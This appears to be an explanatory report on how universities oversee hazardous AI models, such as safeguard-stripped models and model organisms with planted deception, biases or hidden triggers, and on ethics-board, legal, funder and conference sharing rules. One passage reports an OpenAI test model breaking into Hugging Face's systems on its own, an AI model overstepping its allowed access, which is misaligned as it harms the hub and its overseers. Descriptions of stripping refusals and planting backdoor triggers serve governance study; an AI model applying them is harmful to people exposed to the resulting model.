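# Oversight of hazardous AI models made in university research

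## Hazardous research models and the points where someone could review them

University researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes make a model less safe on purpose. They take a model that anyone can download, train it to deceive or to stop refusing harmful requests, and study the result. The model stays on a university computer, and sometimes the researchers also post it on a public website. Universities have committees that review research on people and work with dangerous organisms, but usually no committee reviews how a research group stores a hazardous AI model or whether the group releases it.

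### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set by training on huge amounts of text. The weights turn an input, such as a question, into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, which means that customers can send requests to the models but cannot get the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserved the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a finer scale of seven steps. The scale runs from models that outsiders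 cannot use at all to weights, data and code that anyone may use for any purpose, and places releases of weights alone at the fifth step.

Developers protect a closed model by training it to decline harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, looking for patterns of abuse and closing accounts. Once the weights are public, only the refusal training remains, because the developer no longer controls who runs the model or where. People who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a test report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

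The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Bengio and colleagues give legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical purposes. Fine-tuning is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It can produce a safeguard-stripped model, which no longer refuses harmful requests as its developer trained the original to do. It can also produce a model organism, a model to which researchers have deliberately given a fault, such as deception or a hidden trigger, in order to study that fault. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other animals.

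### What a project leaves behind

A hazardous model artifact is any product of university AI research that could help someone cause serious harm. It may be full or partial model weights, training data or code, and these differ in how much work remains for the person who obtains them.

Releasing a model's full weights leaves almost no points where someone could review its use. A person who has the weights still needs a computer that can run the model, but for smaller models such a computer is easy to get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of findings called *Open-weight models*. It includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year or less.

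Many projects save only an adapter, a small file that records the changes fine-tuning made to a model. An adapter does nothing by itself, but combining it with the original model reproduces the fine-tuned version. If the original is an open-weight model, anyone can download it for free. In practice, an adapter is therefore nearly as useful as the full fine-tuned model, and it is easier to copy.

Someone who has only the training data needs the skill and computing time to run the fine-tuning again, but they can also try the same examples on a stronger model released a year later. Code alone is usually the least useful, though it saves labour. The exception is code that generates the training data, which is nearly as useful as the data.

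In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models with planted biases at Northeastern University in Boston. They published the code and put the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts models for download).

### Why researchers make them

Some safety questions are hard to test without a model organism, which is a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a fault. Interpretability, for example, is the attempt to work out from a model's internal workings what it has learned. If an auditor inspects an ordinary model and finds nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor's tool is poor. With a model organism, the researchers already know what the auditor should find. Wang and colleagues compare eleven earlier projects of this sort, in which the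 planted faults include hidden objectives, secret knowledge and political flattery.

Evaluators use models stripped of their safeguards to find out the worst a model could do. A refusal doesn't show them what answer the model might have given. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so its developer has good reason to find out what the model can do without them before users do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since 2019. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company fine-tuned versions of the model for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

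Testing whether a safeguard survives tampering can also produce a hazardous model, because researchers have to attack the safeguard and may succeed. One of the more promising defences is to filter harmful text out of the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. A researcher who trains the missing knowledge back in has made a model more dangerous than the publicly available one.

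This is mainstream research. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in Singapore in April 2025. The first of its three areas is risk assessment, which includes evaluating potentially dangerous capabilities. The agenda covers only technical research, not policy research.

Closed models are a poor substitute for much of this work because outsiders cannot inspect their weights or freely change them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, said that some providers offer special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

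### How close open models have come to closed ones

A modified copy's abilities depend most on the model it came from. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models were behind closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be longer.

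Other estimates are within a few months of these. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. For skill at cyberattacks, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reported the lag in its title for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two cyber estimates use different tests, so the later one is not evidence that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

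These figures are an upper limit, and plenty of research falls far below it. The two older suites of model organisms that Wang and colleagues re-examined were made from Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B, which have roughly 2 billion and 1 billion weights. A harmless quirk in a model that small endangers hardly anyone. The same procedure would be more worrying if applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a reviewer would want to know the starting model before almost anything else.

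A fair objection is that a public model stripped of its safeguards adds little risk, because the original is already available. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as marginal risk, the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Some evidence supports the objection. AISI tested recent open-weight models as their developers had released them and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards", so a capable attacker would mostly save time by using someone else's stripped version. The objection is weaker for people who could not strip the model themselves, and it fails where the researcher has added knowledge that the original lacked. Bengio and colleagues also caution that small increases in risk, each acceptable when judged alone, can add up to a large one.

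### How harm could follow

The simplest route is deliberate release. A group posts its model so that others can check the findings or build on them, and someone with other purposes downloads it. Bengio and colleagues regard deleting the model's page from a hub as a real barrier to many casual users, but deletion cannot undo the release, because anyone who has already made a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere.

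A model can also be stolen or leaked. A departing student might keep a copy, or somebody might set a private page to public by mistake. The published evidence on theft concerns companies. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they describe other security breaches at leading firms. Anyone can download the original of a university's modified model for free, so a thief would gain only the modification. That is worth little if it only strips safeguards, but it could be worth a great deal if it adds knowledge of weapons. If the files are stored privately on a hub, their safety depends on the hub's own security. In the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"*.

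The third route requires no malice. Someone downloads a model organism, or a model that a stranger has built from one, and uses it without knowing about the fault. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that its makers cannot ensure that anyone adopts a correction. Good research practice makes the fault harder to notice. Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should resemble the original in everything except the planted fault, because a visibly damaged model is a poor test of an auditor's tools. In one older suite, the models kept about 86% of the original's score for chat quality and 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning, and retraining by another method recovered a significant part of the loss. Such damage might make a user suspicious, but a well-made organism would not show it. A warning on the model's web page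 helps only those who download the model from that page.

The timing of a review within a project matters because a decision about release doesn't secure files left unprotected on a shared computer, and good security doesn't protect a user who downloads a faulty model in good faith.

### One project in five stages

The Northeastern project began as a proposal to plant three biases in a model's clinical reasoning: toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, toward aggressive treatment for young patients, and toward low doses for Asian patients. The team used multiple-choice medical questions from four public collections. During training, it fine-tuned models by more than one method and blended the results with the original model. This stage produced the first faulty weights.

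Storage tends to get the least thought, and the number of files grows quickly. For one part of the same paper, the team retrained 80 models from another group's suite. The next stage was sharing, which the team did by open download. A group that wants more control can use a gated repository, a model page where people can download files only after the author or an automatic system grants their request. Managed access is stricter, because the group shares only with people whose identity and purpose it has checked, on agreed terms. The last stage was publication, in October 2026, of a paper that links to the files.

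| Stage | What exists by then | Who could review it | What that body is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A written plan | Ethics board | A committee that reviews research on people; in the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) |
| Proposal | A plan and a budget | Funder | The agency, foundation or company that pays for the work |
| Training | The first hazardous weights | Computing centre | The university or national facility whose machines do the training |
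| Storage | Checkpoints, data and code | Computing centre | The same facility, if it also holds the files |
| Sharing | Copies in other people's hands | Model hub | The website that hosts the download |
| Publication | A paper, often with links | Conference or journal | The editors and expert reviewers who decide what to publish |

American ethics boards work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that defines human-subjects research and the boards' duties. A project built on exam-style questions may have no human subjects under that definition. Many universities also have a biosafety committee, called an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) in the United States, which reviews work with biological hazards. The table omits this committee because the project was done entirely by computer (in silico) and involved no laboratory work for it to review.

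The hub and the conference are outside the university, and a model usually reaches them only after its makers have decided to share it. Some conferences require authors to fill in a checklist that includes a question about releasing hazardous models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), a simulation study with no hazardous model in it, has such a checklist attached, and its authors answered that the item on safeguards for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse" did not apply to them.

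## What ethics-board rules and other law cover

The ethics board sees a project earlier than almost anyone else. In the United States, it has legal power to approve a study, require changes or reject it, and to suspend one that has caused unexpected serious harm to participants. It has these powers only over research that the Common Rule covers. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the rule's text as of 4 June 2026.

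### The tests, in order

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A university may hold privately funded projects to the same standard, but the rule doesn't require it to. For work within the rule's scope, an ethics board first asks whether it is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Almost any AI safety project intended for publication meets this definition.

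Next the board asks whether the research involves a human subject, which the regulation defines as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information in one of two ways. The first is interacting with the person or intervening, which includes changing the person's surroundings for the study. The second is obtaining, using or generating identifiable private information, which the researcher can do without meeting the person.

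If researchers have no contact with the people the information is about, the rule covers the study only if that information is private and identifiable. Private information is what a person can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is. Even then, some studies are exempt from full review, including those that reuse identifiable information that is already public, or private information that the researchers record in a form that doesn't reveal whose it is.

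When a board does review a study, it considers the participants' safety, consent and privacy, and how the researchers chose them. The board must find the risks to participants reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under Section 46.111(a)(2), however, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks that "fall within the purview of its responsibility". The section's only example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy.

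It is debatable whether this wording covers the release of a model, because a file of weights is not quite knowledge, and someone can run it without learning anything from the paper. A board might therefore argue that posting the file is part of conducting the research and so falls outside the exclusion. Even then, the board would have little basis for considering harm to strangers from a downloaded model, because the risks it weighs under the same provision are risks to research subjects.

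### The tests applied to three projects

If a group fine-tunes an open-weight model on a public collection of harmful questions and answers until it stops refusing, the work is research, but it has no human subjects because the group doesn't talk to anyone or collect information about anyone. The Common Rule therefore doesn't apply. If some of the training text came from real people's public posts, the exemption for public information would probably cover it. The board would be correct to say that the project needs no review, however dangerous the resulting model is.

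Suppose the group wants to know how much the stripped model would help someone with bad intentions. It recruits volunteers, gives some the model and the others only a search engine, and scores how well they plan a dangerous task. These volunteers are human subjects because the group interacts with them and records their scores. The rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions", such as having people solve puzzles in noisy conditions, but only if they are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend. A cautious board would hesitate to exempt this study on that basis.

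The board would ask what the volunteers know when they agree to take part, whether the material could distress them and who can see their scores. A leaked list of the people who did well at the task could seriously harm them. The board would count the value of the finding in the study's favour, but it would not consider what happens to the model afterwards. Unless the board decides otherwise, its continuing review can also end once only data analysis remains, which is often when a group starts thinking about releasing the model.

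Ethics-board rules might cover a leak in one narrow case. Boards must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", so a group whose model leaked during the volunteer study might have to tell the board, though copies would already be circulating by then.

An ethics board has more to review when a hospital group fine-tunes a model on patient notes. The notes are private and usually identify the patient, but the work may still be exempt if the group records them without identities or if HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already governs their use. The model's weights can also be a privacy risk, because a language model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them for outside users.

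*IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a set of slides, includes a sample answer for a group that fine-tunes a language model on identifiable notes to predict Alzheimer's risk. In that answer, the group removes the notes from the training workspace after fine-tuning, keeps the model on a protected server, and does not distribute it. Any reuse needs a new privacy review. Chuan Huang is a radiology researcher who has reviewed for the ethics board at Emory University in Atlanta since 2016, but the slides carry a notice that they are not official Emory policy.

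An ethics board can stop researchers from putting a model's weights on the internet, but it does so to protect the privacy of the patients whose notes were used to train it. If the researchers had also removed the model's safeguards, but had anonymised the notes so well that no patient information could leak, the board would have no ground for objecting to a public release.

Paid online workers are harder to classify. AI researchers interact with them by hiring them to write test questions or rate a model's answers, but the definition of a human subject also requires information about the worker. A rating of how dangerous an answer is seems to be information about the answer. If the researchers also study which workers gave which ratings, and why, the workers start to look like subjects. Two groups could hire the same people for nearly the same task and reasonably disagree about whether to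 consult a board. This makes only a modest difference to the oversight of hazardous models, because a board that took the case would review the workers' consent and the effect of reading disturbing text all day, but wouldn't rule on the model's weights.

### What the federal advisers concluded in 2022

The US health department (HHS) asked its advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP) what "about whom" means in AI research. In its reply, approved in July 2022, the committee said only that people count as human subjects when the research involves their identifiable private information, which left open whether crowdworkers count.

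SACHRP found that much AI research complies with the rules but does not necessarily protect people adequately. AI developers mostly reuse data collected for other purposes, and the exemptions for public and anonymised data date from before such reuse was common. Only a minority of projects would need review. Even for those, the committee expected most boards to read the long-range clause as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or entrenched bias.

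SACHRP also noted that, under the rules, a board may count benefits to anyone but only risks to participants. The committee was thinking of bias and privacy and did not discuss the misuse of released models, where the imbalance is, if anything, greater. In the volunteer study, a board could count the finding's value to national security but would have to leave out the danger of the model that produced it.

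A few months earlier, the committee had taken a broader view of what boards may do. In SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), it noted that the regulations do not forbid boards to consider people outside the study, and it recommended that boards do so when the risk is more than minimal. The simplest case is a relative who might catch an infection from a volunteer. To limit this duty, the committee used a test of causal proximity, based on whether a harm comes directly from the research or depends on a chain of later events. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The board would consider stigma for the families, which is a direct effect, but not harsher surveillance of such families if politicians later took up the findings.

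By that test, the misuse of a downloaded model looks remote, since a stranger has to find the file, intend harm and succeed. That would be a strange result, because the model's whole danger lies in such misuse. SACHRP's advice also applies only to studies that already have human subjects. It held sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors responsible for harm from other research. SACHRP wanted ethics boards to rely on a university's specialist bodies where they exist, such as radiation safety or biosafety committees, but there is usually no such body for hazardous AI models.

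Neither opinion changed the regulation, and federal follow-up has become less likely. The committee was terminated on 31 March 2025, according to its page on the HHS website. The federal office that oversees ethics boards shrank to about 10 people that spring, compared with about 40 at full staffing, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

### How boards have adapted to AI

Without new federal rules, some universities have written their own procedures. At Emory, as Huang describes it, researchers submit an AI form with their protocol. Staff screen it, and an AI specialist joins the review if the study raises a concern that needs one. The specialist advises the board, which makes the decision. The board is responsible for an AI problem only if the problem affects participants and could change what the board requires. For example, if a model misreads old brain scans and no patient's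 care depends on the result, its errors are mainly a scientific matter.

The form asks whether the group will keep the model or share it outside the team. A reviewer of hazardous models would want the same answers, so a university wouldn't need much new paperwork to collect them. At present, a "yes" leads to questions about privacy and participants. One trigger for bringing in the specialist is a plan to distribute a model that was trained on identifiable information and may disclose it.

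*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general scheme that adjusts the depth of review to a project's likely effect on people. While a system is only learning from existing data, the board looks mainly at the data and the scientific design. Review becomes more demanding when people assess the system's outputs, and most demanding when those outputs influence real decisions, such as those about treatment or schooling. The board then expects continuing monitoring, a way for humans to overrule the system, and a plan for shutting it down.

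The scheme's developers presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and they count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted it. Their evidence that it works is this uptake and favourable comments from reviewers, who reported feeling more confident. They criticise an earlier pilot at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for not showing that its extra questions changed any outcome, but the same criticism applies to their own scheme.

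The scale does not measure what makes a model hazardous. A model stripped of its safeguards that never advises a patient or grades a student could stay at the lightest level of review throughout its life, even if the research group posted it for anyone to download. Eto and colleagues provide for other governance bodies to take responsibility for a tool once it leaves research for live use. That makes sense for a hospital, which has managers to receive the tool, but a model posted on a public hub has no such recipient.

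The University of Washington based its own guidance on an earlier version of the scheme and went further in one respect. Since August 2025 it has interpreted the definition of a human subject more broadly, so some AI projects on anonymised data now need review because AI may be able to identify the people behind the data. The guidance covers only research led by the School of Medicine that enrols the university's patients or uses its medical data, but it shows that a university can widen its board's reach without waiting for a federal rule.

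### Marymount's rule

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a short notice to researchers at Marymount University in Virginia, requires ethics-board review of any research that uses AI or machine learning, "regardless of human subject involvement". The notice adds that most such projects may qualify for exemption. As written, the rule would cover a group that strips a model's safeguards using public data, even though the Common Rule does not.

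It is much less clear what the board could then decide about the model. Marymount University's *Institutional Review Board* (2020), a web page updated in October 2025, says the board can require changes to research or disapprove it, but describes the board's job as reviewing research that involves human subjects. The new rule sends more projects to the board but does not clearly extend its job beyond such research.

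Marymount University's *IRB Manual Major Changes Summary* (2025) describes a new section of the board's manual, approved that August, which requires review for training AI and for reusing existing data. It lists de-identification and group harms as considerations. Including group harms goes further than SACHRP expected of most boards, which it thought would consider such harms outside their remit. The summary doesn't mention storing or releasing model weights.

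The federal criteria would not help a Marymount reviewer assess a stripped model, because they concern human subjects and the research has none. The Common Rule's exemptions don't fit well either, since they classify studies that do have human subjects. The reviewer could ask where the files will be kept and who will get them, and might persuade the research group to be careful. To refuse approval, the reviewer would have to rely on the university's own authority, and the group could fairly ask which standard it had failed. The surest benefit of Marymount's rule is that someone outside the group would know the model existed.

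### Should ethics boards look further?

The best argument for keeping the boards' remit narrow is their members' limited expertise. The Common Rule requires each board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. Such a group is well suited to judging whether a consent form is honest, but has no special ability to judge whether an adapter file gives a novice useful knowledge about weapons. A board may invite specialists to help, but they can't vote.

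The workload of ethics boards is also a concern. SACHRP acknowledged complaints of "mission creep", in which boards take on duties such as handling financial conflicts of interest and ethics training, and have less time for participants. Marymount's manual allows 15 days for an initial review. That is tolerable for one study, but a computer science department where nearly every project uses AI would send the board many submissions that need no attention.

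The third consideration is academic freedom, which the long-range clause does protect. Without the clause, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members feared what politicians would do with the results. The protection matters less for model weights, because a group told to keep them on a secure server can still study its question and publish the answer, although other researchers will find the work harder to check.

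One objection to the narrow remit is that the people most exposed to AI research are seldom its participants. Elisa Hurley, then executive director of the research ethics association PRIM&R, made this case in the association's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022). She argued that the greatest danger is to the people on whom others later use the system. One of her examples is a 2017 study that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, which critics feared repressive governments might use. She objected to the same imbalance between benefits and risks that SACHRP had noticed.

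Hurley is right about the imbalance, but that doesn't mean the ethics board should correct it. SACHRP thought many of the foreseeable harms of AI extend beyond any single institution and should be handled at the federal level, partly because separate university rules would protect some people better than others. The Common Rule also allows for other reviewers. Under section 46.112, university officials can reject a study the board has approved, and under section 46.101(d), a federal agency head can extend some or all of the rule to research it would not otherwise cover. Stanford University has tried a separate review of risks to society, tied to funding. A second committee with the right specialists would answer the objection about expertise, but it would still mean extra work.

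### Ethics boards outside the United States

A Swiss case shows that an ethics board can foresee a problem but lack the power to stop it. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) recounts how, between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an AI experiment on the discussion site Reddit without users' consent. They posted AI-written messages in a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but the principal investigator had received a warning.

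"Approval" overstates what the project received from the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The project went to the committee in April 2024 as four studies, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and Swissinfo reported that only one of them involved AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson confirmed to 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force and that the researchers are responsible for their own work (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

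Whether Switzerland's Human Research Act applies to a project depends on the project's aim, not its methods, according to the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants that the faculty committee issued after the affair. The Act covers research that seeks generalisable knowledge about human diseases or about the structure and function of the body. A study of political persuasion or the removal of a model's safeguards would ordinarily fall outside it.

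An American ethics board with jurisdiction over the Reddit study could have refused it, because the researchers were interacting with living people and collecting their replies. The board that reviewed the study did not have that power. If the researchers had only built the persuasive model and posted it online, neither board could have refused the work, because there would have been no participants to protect.

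Other countries' guidelines also cover harm to people outside the study. SACHRP noted in its 2022 review that Canada's national policy recognises harm to "participants or others", including whole communities. Under Australia's guidelines, ethics committees should consider unknown risks to public safety when they review transplants from animals to humans, where a new infection could spread well beyond the patient. Australia's provision is the closer precedent for hazardous models because it names a particular danger for the committee to weigh, although the committee still reviews the project because it involves a patient.

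### Research exemptions in other law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A hazardous model that stays in the laboratory is therefore outside the Act. Posting it on a model hub could end the exemption, because the Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But the Act is aimed at commercial activity, so a university's free release may not count as placing the model on the market.

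Even then, few university projects would take on a developer's duties. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a university machine uses a tiny fraction of that, even when it removes a capable model's safeguards.

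American export controls are almost backwards for overseeing hazardous models, because they may restrict sending weights privately to a vetted colleague abroad more than posting them for everyone. Under the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified software and technology generally fall outside the controls once they are available to the public without restriction, and a similar provision covers fundamental research intended for publication. A January 2025 rule would have added controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, though not open-weight ones. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

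State laws target the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large research university can have more revenue than that, but its models would normally fall below the computing threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were engaged in academic research.

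## What open-science rules ask researchers to share

Few of these laws would stop a university group from posting a hazardous model, and grant and conference rules often push the group towards sharing. Public funders want other scientists to be able to check and reuse the work they pay for. Some computing conferences reject papers whose authors withhold their materials without a good reason. Almost all of these rules allow exceptions, but they rarely mention model weights or the risk that a stranger will misuse them.

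### American funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, tightened its grant terms in January 2026. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) requires grant holders to share all data supporting a publication when it appears. NSF also now expects them to share software, which it previously only encouraged.

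The notice doesn't mention model weights, which don't fit neatly into either data or software. They are a file of numbers produced by a project, as data often are, but a computer can run them like software. A group that wanted to keep its weights private could argue that the data behind its paper are the model's recorded answers, and that the model is only the instrument that produced them, much as an astronomer shares measurements but not the telescope. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike a telescope, can be copied at almost no cost.

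NSF's examples of grounds for an exception include people's privacy and rights, the validity of results and the legitimate interests of investigators. Misuse by third parties isn't among them, but a group could still propose it. Timing is a bigger problem, because researchers must justify an exception in the data management and sharing plan submitted with their proposal, before they have trained anything. The plan then becomes a condition of the award, as Duke University Libraries' *Changes to Federal Data Management and Sharing Plans* (2026) explains. A group that discovers in its second year that its model is more dangerous than expected may need NSF's permission to depart from the plan.

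The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives researchers more discretion over what they share. Its policy (NIH, 2020), in force since January 2023, does not uniformly require them to share all data. NIH expects them to share as much as is appropriate of their scientific data, meaning recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate findings. The definition mentions neither software nor model weights. A library guide at Ohio State University includes "models" among the data the policy covers, but that is the library's interpretation. NIH's separate definition of research software, quoted in *best practices for research software in open science* (Yu, Duglan and colleagues, 2024), lists source code, algorithms, scripts, workflows and executables, but not weights.

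NIH has dealt with weights directly in one case, when it temporarily paused the sharing of generative AI models and their parameters that researchers had based on access-controlled human genomic data. The pause was meant to protect the genomic data, so it wouldn't cover a model that merely lacks safeguards. But it shows that a funder can tell its grant holders to keep a whole class of weights private.

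NIH accepts legal, ethical and technical reasons for limiting what researchers share, and it clarified in the final policy that these reasons don't apply only to data about people. A group could therefore give possible misuse as an ethical reason even if its project involved no patients. *Sharing Research Resources*, a section of NIH's grants policy, says applicants should offer a "compelling rationale", which NIH assesses. Since 25 May 2026, applicants have had at most 300 words for this rationale, on a form that Duke University Libraries describe as mainly yes-or-no questions.

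Universities help applicants fill in these plans. UC Merced's *FAQ* gives good reasons for withholding data, such as the terms of participants' consent, a legal prohibition or an agreement with a partner. It also gives poor ones, such as expecting that few people will use the data. None of its examples fits a hazardous model.

NIH wants unique research resources developed with its money to be available to "qualified individuals within the scientific community", and a group could provide that access to a hazardous model through managed access. NIH also dropped a proposed question about data security from its guidance on data-sharing plans, because it thought institutions and repositories were better placed to handle it. An NIH official can therefore learn from a plan where a group intends to share its files, but not learn how the group protects them until then.

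President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires federal agencies to release the models, including source code, that they hold and have used to produce influential scientific information, such as a forecast behind a major regulation. It makes exceptions for legal prohibitions, national security and confidential business information. The order would cover a university's model organism only if an agency obtained the model and used it to produce such information.

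The White House science office applied the order's aims to funded research in softer terms, telling agencies to encourage the deposit of raw data and code in public repositories "where appropriate" (OSTP, 2025). Daniel (2025) reported in *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* that agencies' plans for carrying out the order mostly continued or expanded what they were already doing. The order still affects grant holders indirectly, because NSF revised its sharing terms to match its plan for carrying out the order.

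### Britain and the European Union

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's main public research funders, regards research data as a public good that researchers should share with as few restrictions as possible. It recognises legal, ethical and commercial reasons for withholding data. Since April 2022, research articles from UKRI-funded work have had to state how readers can get the underlying data, even if the data are unavailable. The UKRI council that funds most computer science defines data much as NIH does, as what other scientists need to validate a finding, which leaves the same uncertainty about weights. A group could probably comply by publishing its scores and a sentence explaining why it is withholding the weights.

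Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, asks for data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Its standard grant agreement applies this principle to the digital research data that a project generates, a phrase broad enough to include model weights. But the agreement also lists models, along with software and algorithms, as research outputs distinct from data. For these other outputs, researchers generally have to tell readers what they would need to validate the findings, but don't have to provide it.

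If weights count as data, a Horizon Europe group can keep them closed to protect its legitimate interests or to meet its other obligations under the grant, including those on ethics and security. It must justify the decision in its data management plan. The group has to update that plan regularly, which gives it a chance to reconsider if a hazard emerges late in the project.

### How conferences check what authors share

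Conferences have more immediate leverage than funders because they can refuse to publish a paper. In computing, an artifact is anything a paper's results depend on, such as code, a dataset or a model, hazardous or not. Many conferences run artifact evaluation, in which a committee checks that the files are available and, if the authors want, that they work and reproduce the results. Papers that pass earn badges.

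USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required authors to share their artifacts publicly and permanently. Its *Ethics and open science policy* made failure to do so grounds for immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. Under its *Submission instructions*, the committee checked that authors had posted everything they promised, and papers lost their acceptance if anything was missing. For the 2025 meeting, its *Badges* recommended depositing the files in Zenodo, a public research archive, under a lasting reference. This protects other researchers from dead links, but it also prevents authors who regret releasing a hazardous model from deleting the page, which is their only remedy.

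For the 2026 meeting, USENIX, the association that runs the conference, let authors request an exemption because of licences, nondisclosure agreements or ethical concerns. Its examples of sensitive artifacts were interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Authors still had to share whatever they could, and USENIX advised them to consult the chairs beforehand if in doubt.

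The rules for 2027 apply more directly to hazardous models. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists models among the artifacts and accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for not making one public. Every submission must include an Open Science appendix, in which authors describe the artifacts and how to get them, or request an exemption and explain why they can't provide them. ACM CCS, another large security conference, includes a similar appendix in its 2026 paper template.

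USENIX asks authors to submit even artifacts exempt from publication for review if at all possible, through anonymous links with no tracking. Only the assigned committee members may have access, and they must keep the files confidential. The ban on tracking protects the reviewers' anonymity, but a group that supplied a model with its safeguards removed this way could not tell who had downloaded it or whether anyone had shared the link. It would be safer to offer the model's recorded answers and explain in the appendix why the weights are missing.

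USENIX also made its ethics appendix optional for 2027, though it strongly encourages authors to write one. Authors must therefore explain in writing why they are withholding a model, but if they release it they only have to say where it is, unless a reviewer asks for more.

### What a replication needs

How much a group loses by withholding its model's weights depends on what others need to check. In a hypothetical study with a typical design, a group builds a model organism that gives harmful answers only when a certain phrase comes before the question. With the phrase, the model answers 180 of 200 test questions harmfully before a round of safety training and 170 afterward. The group concludes that safety training barely weakens the hidden trigger.

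| What the group shares | What an outsider can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | Whether the design and the arithmetic support the claim | The idea and the outline of the method |
| Recorded answers and scores | Whether the answers really were harmful, and which ones changed | The answers, some of which may be dangerous |
| Code and training data | Whether the same procedure gives the same result again | A recipe that others may be able to apply to stronger models |
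| Supervised access | Whether the trigger works on new questions | Answers to a known person, from a model on the group's machine |
| The weights | Almost anything about how the finished model behaves and works inside | The model itself, permanently |

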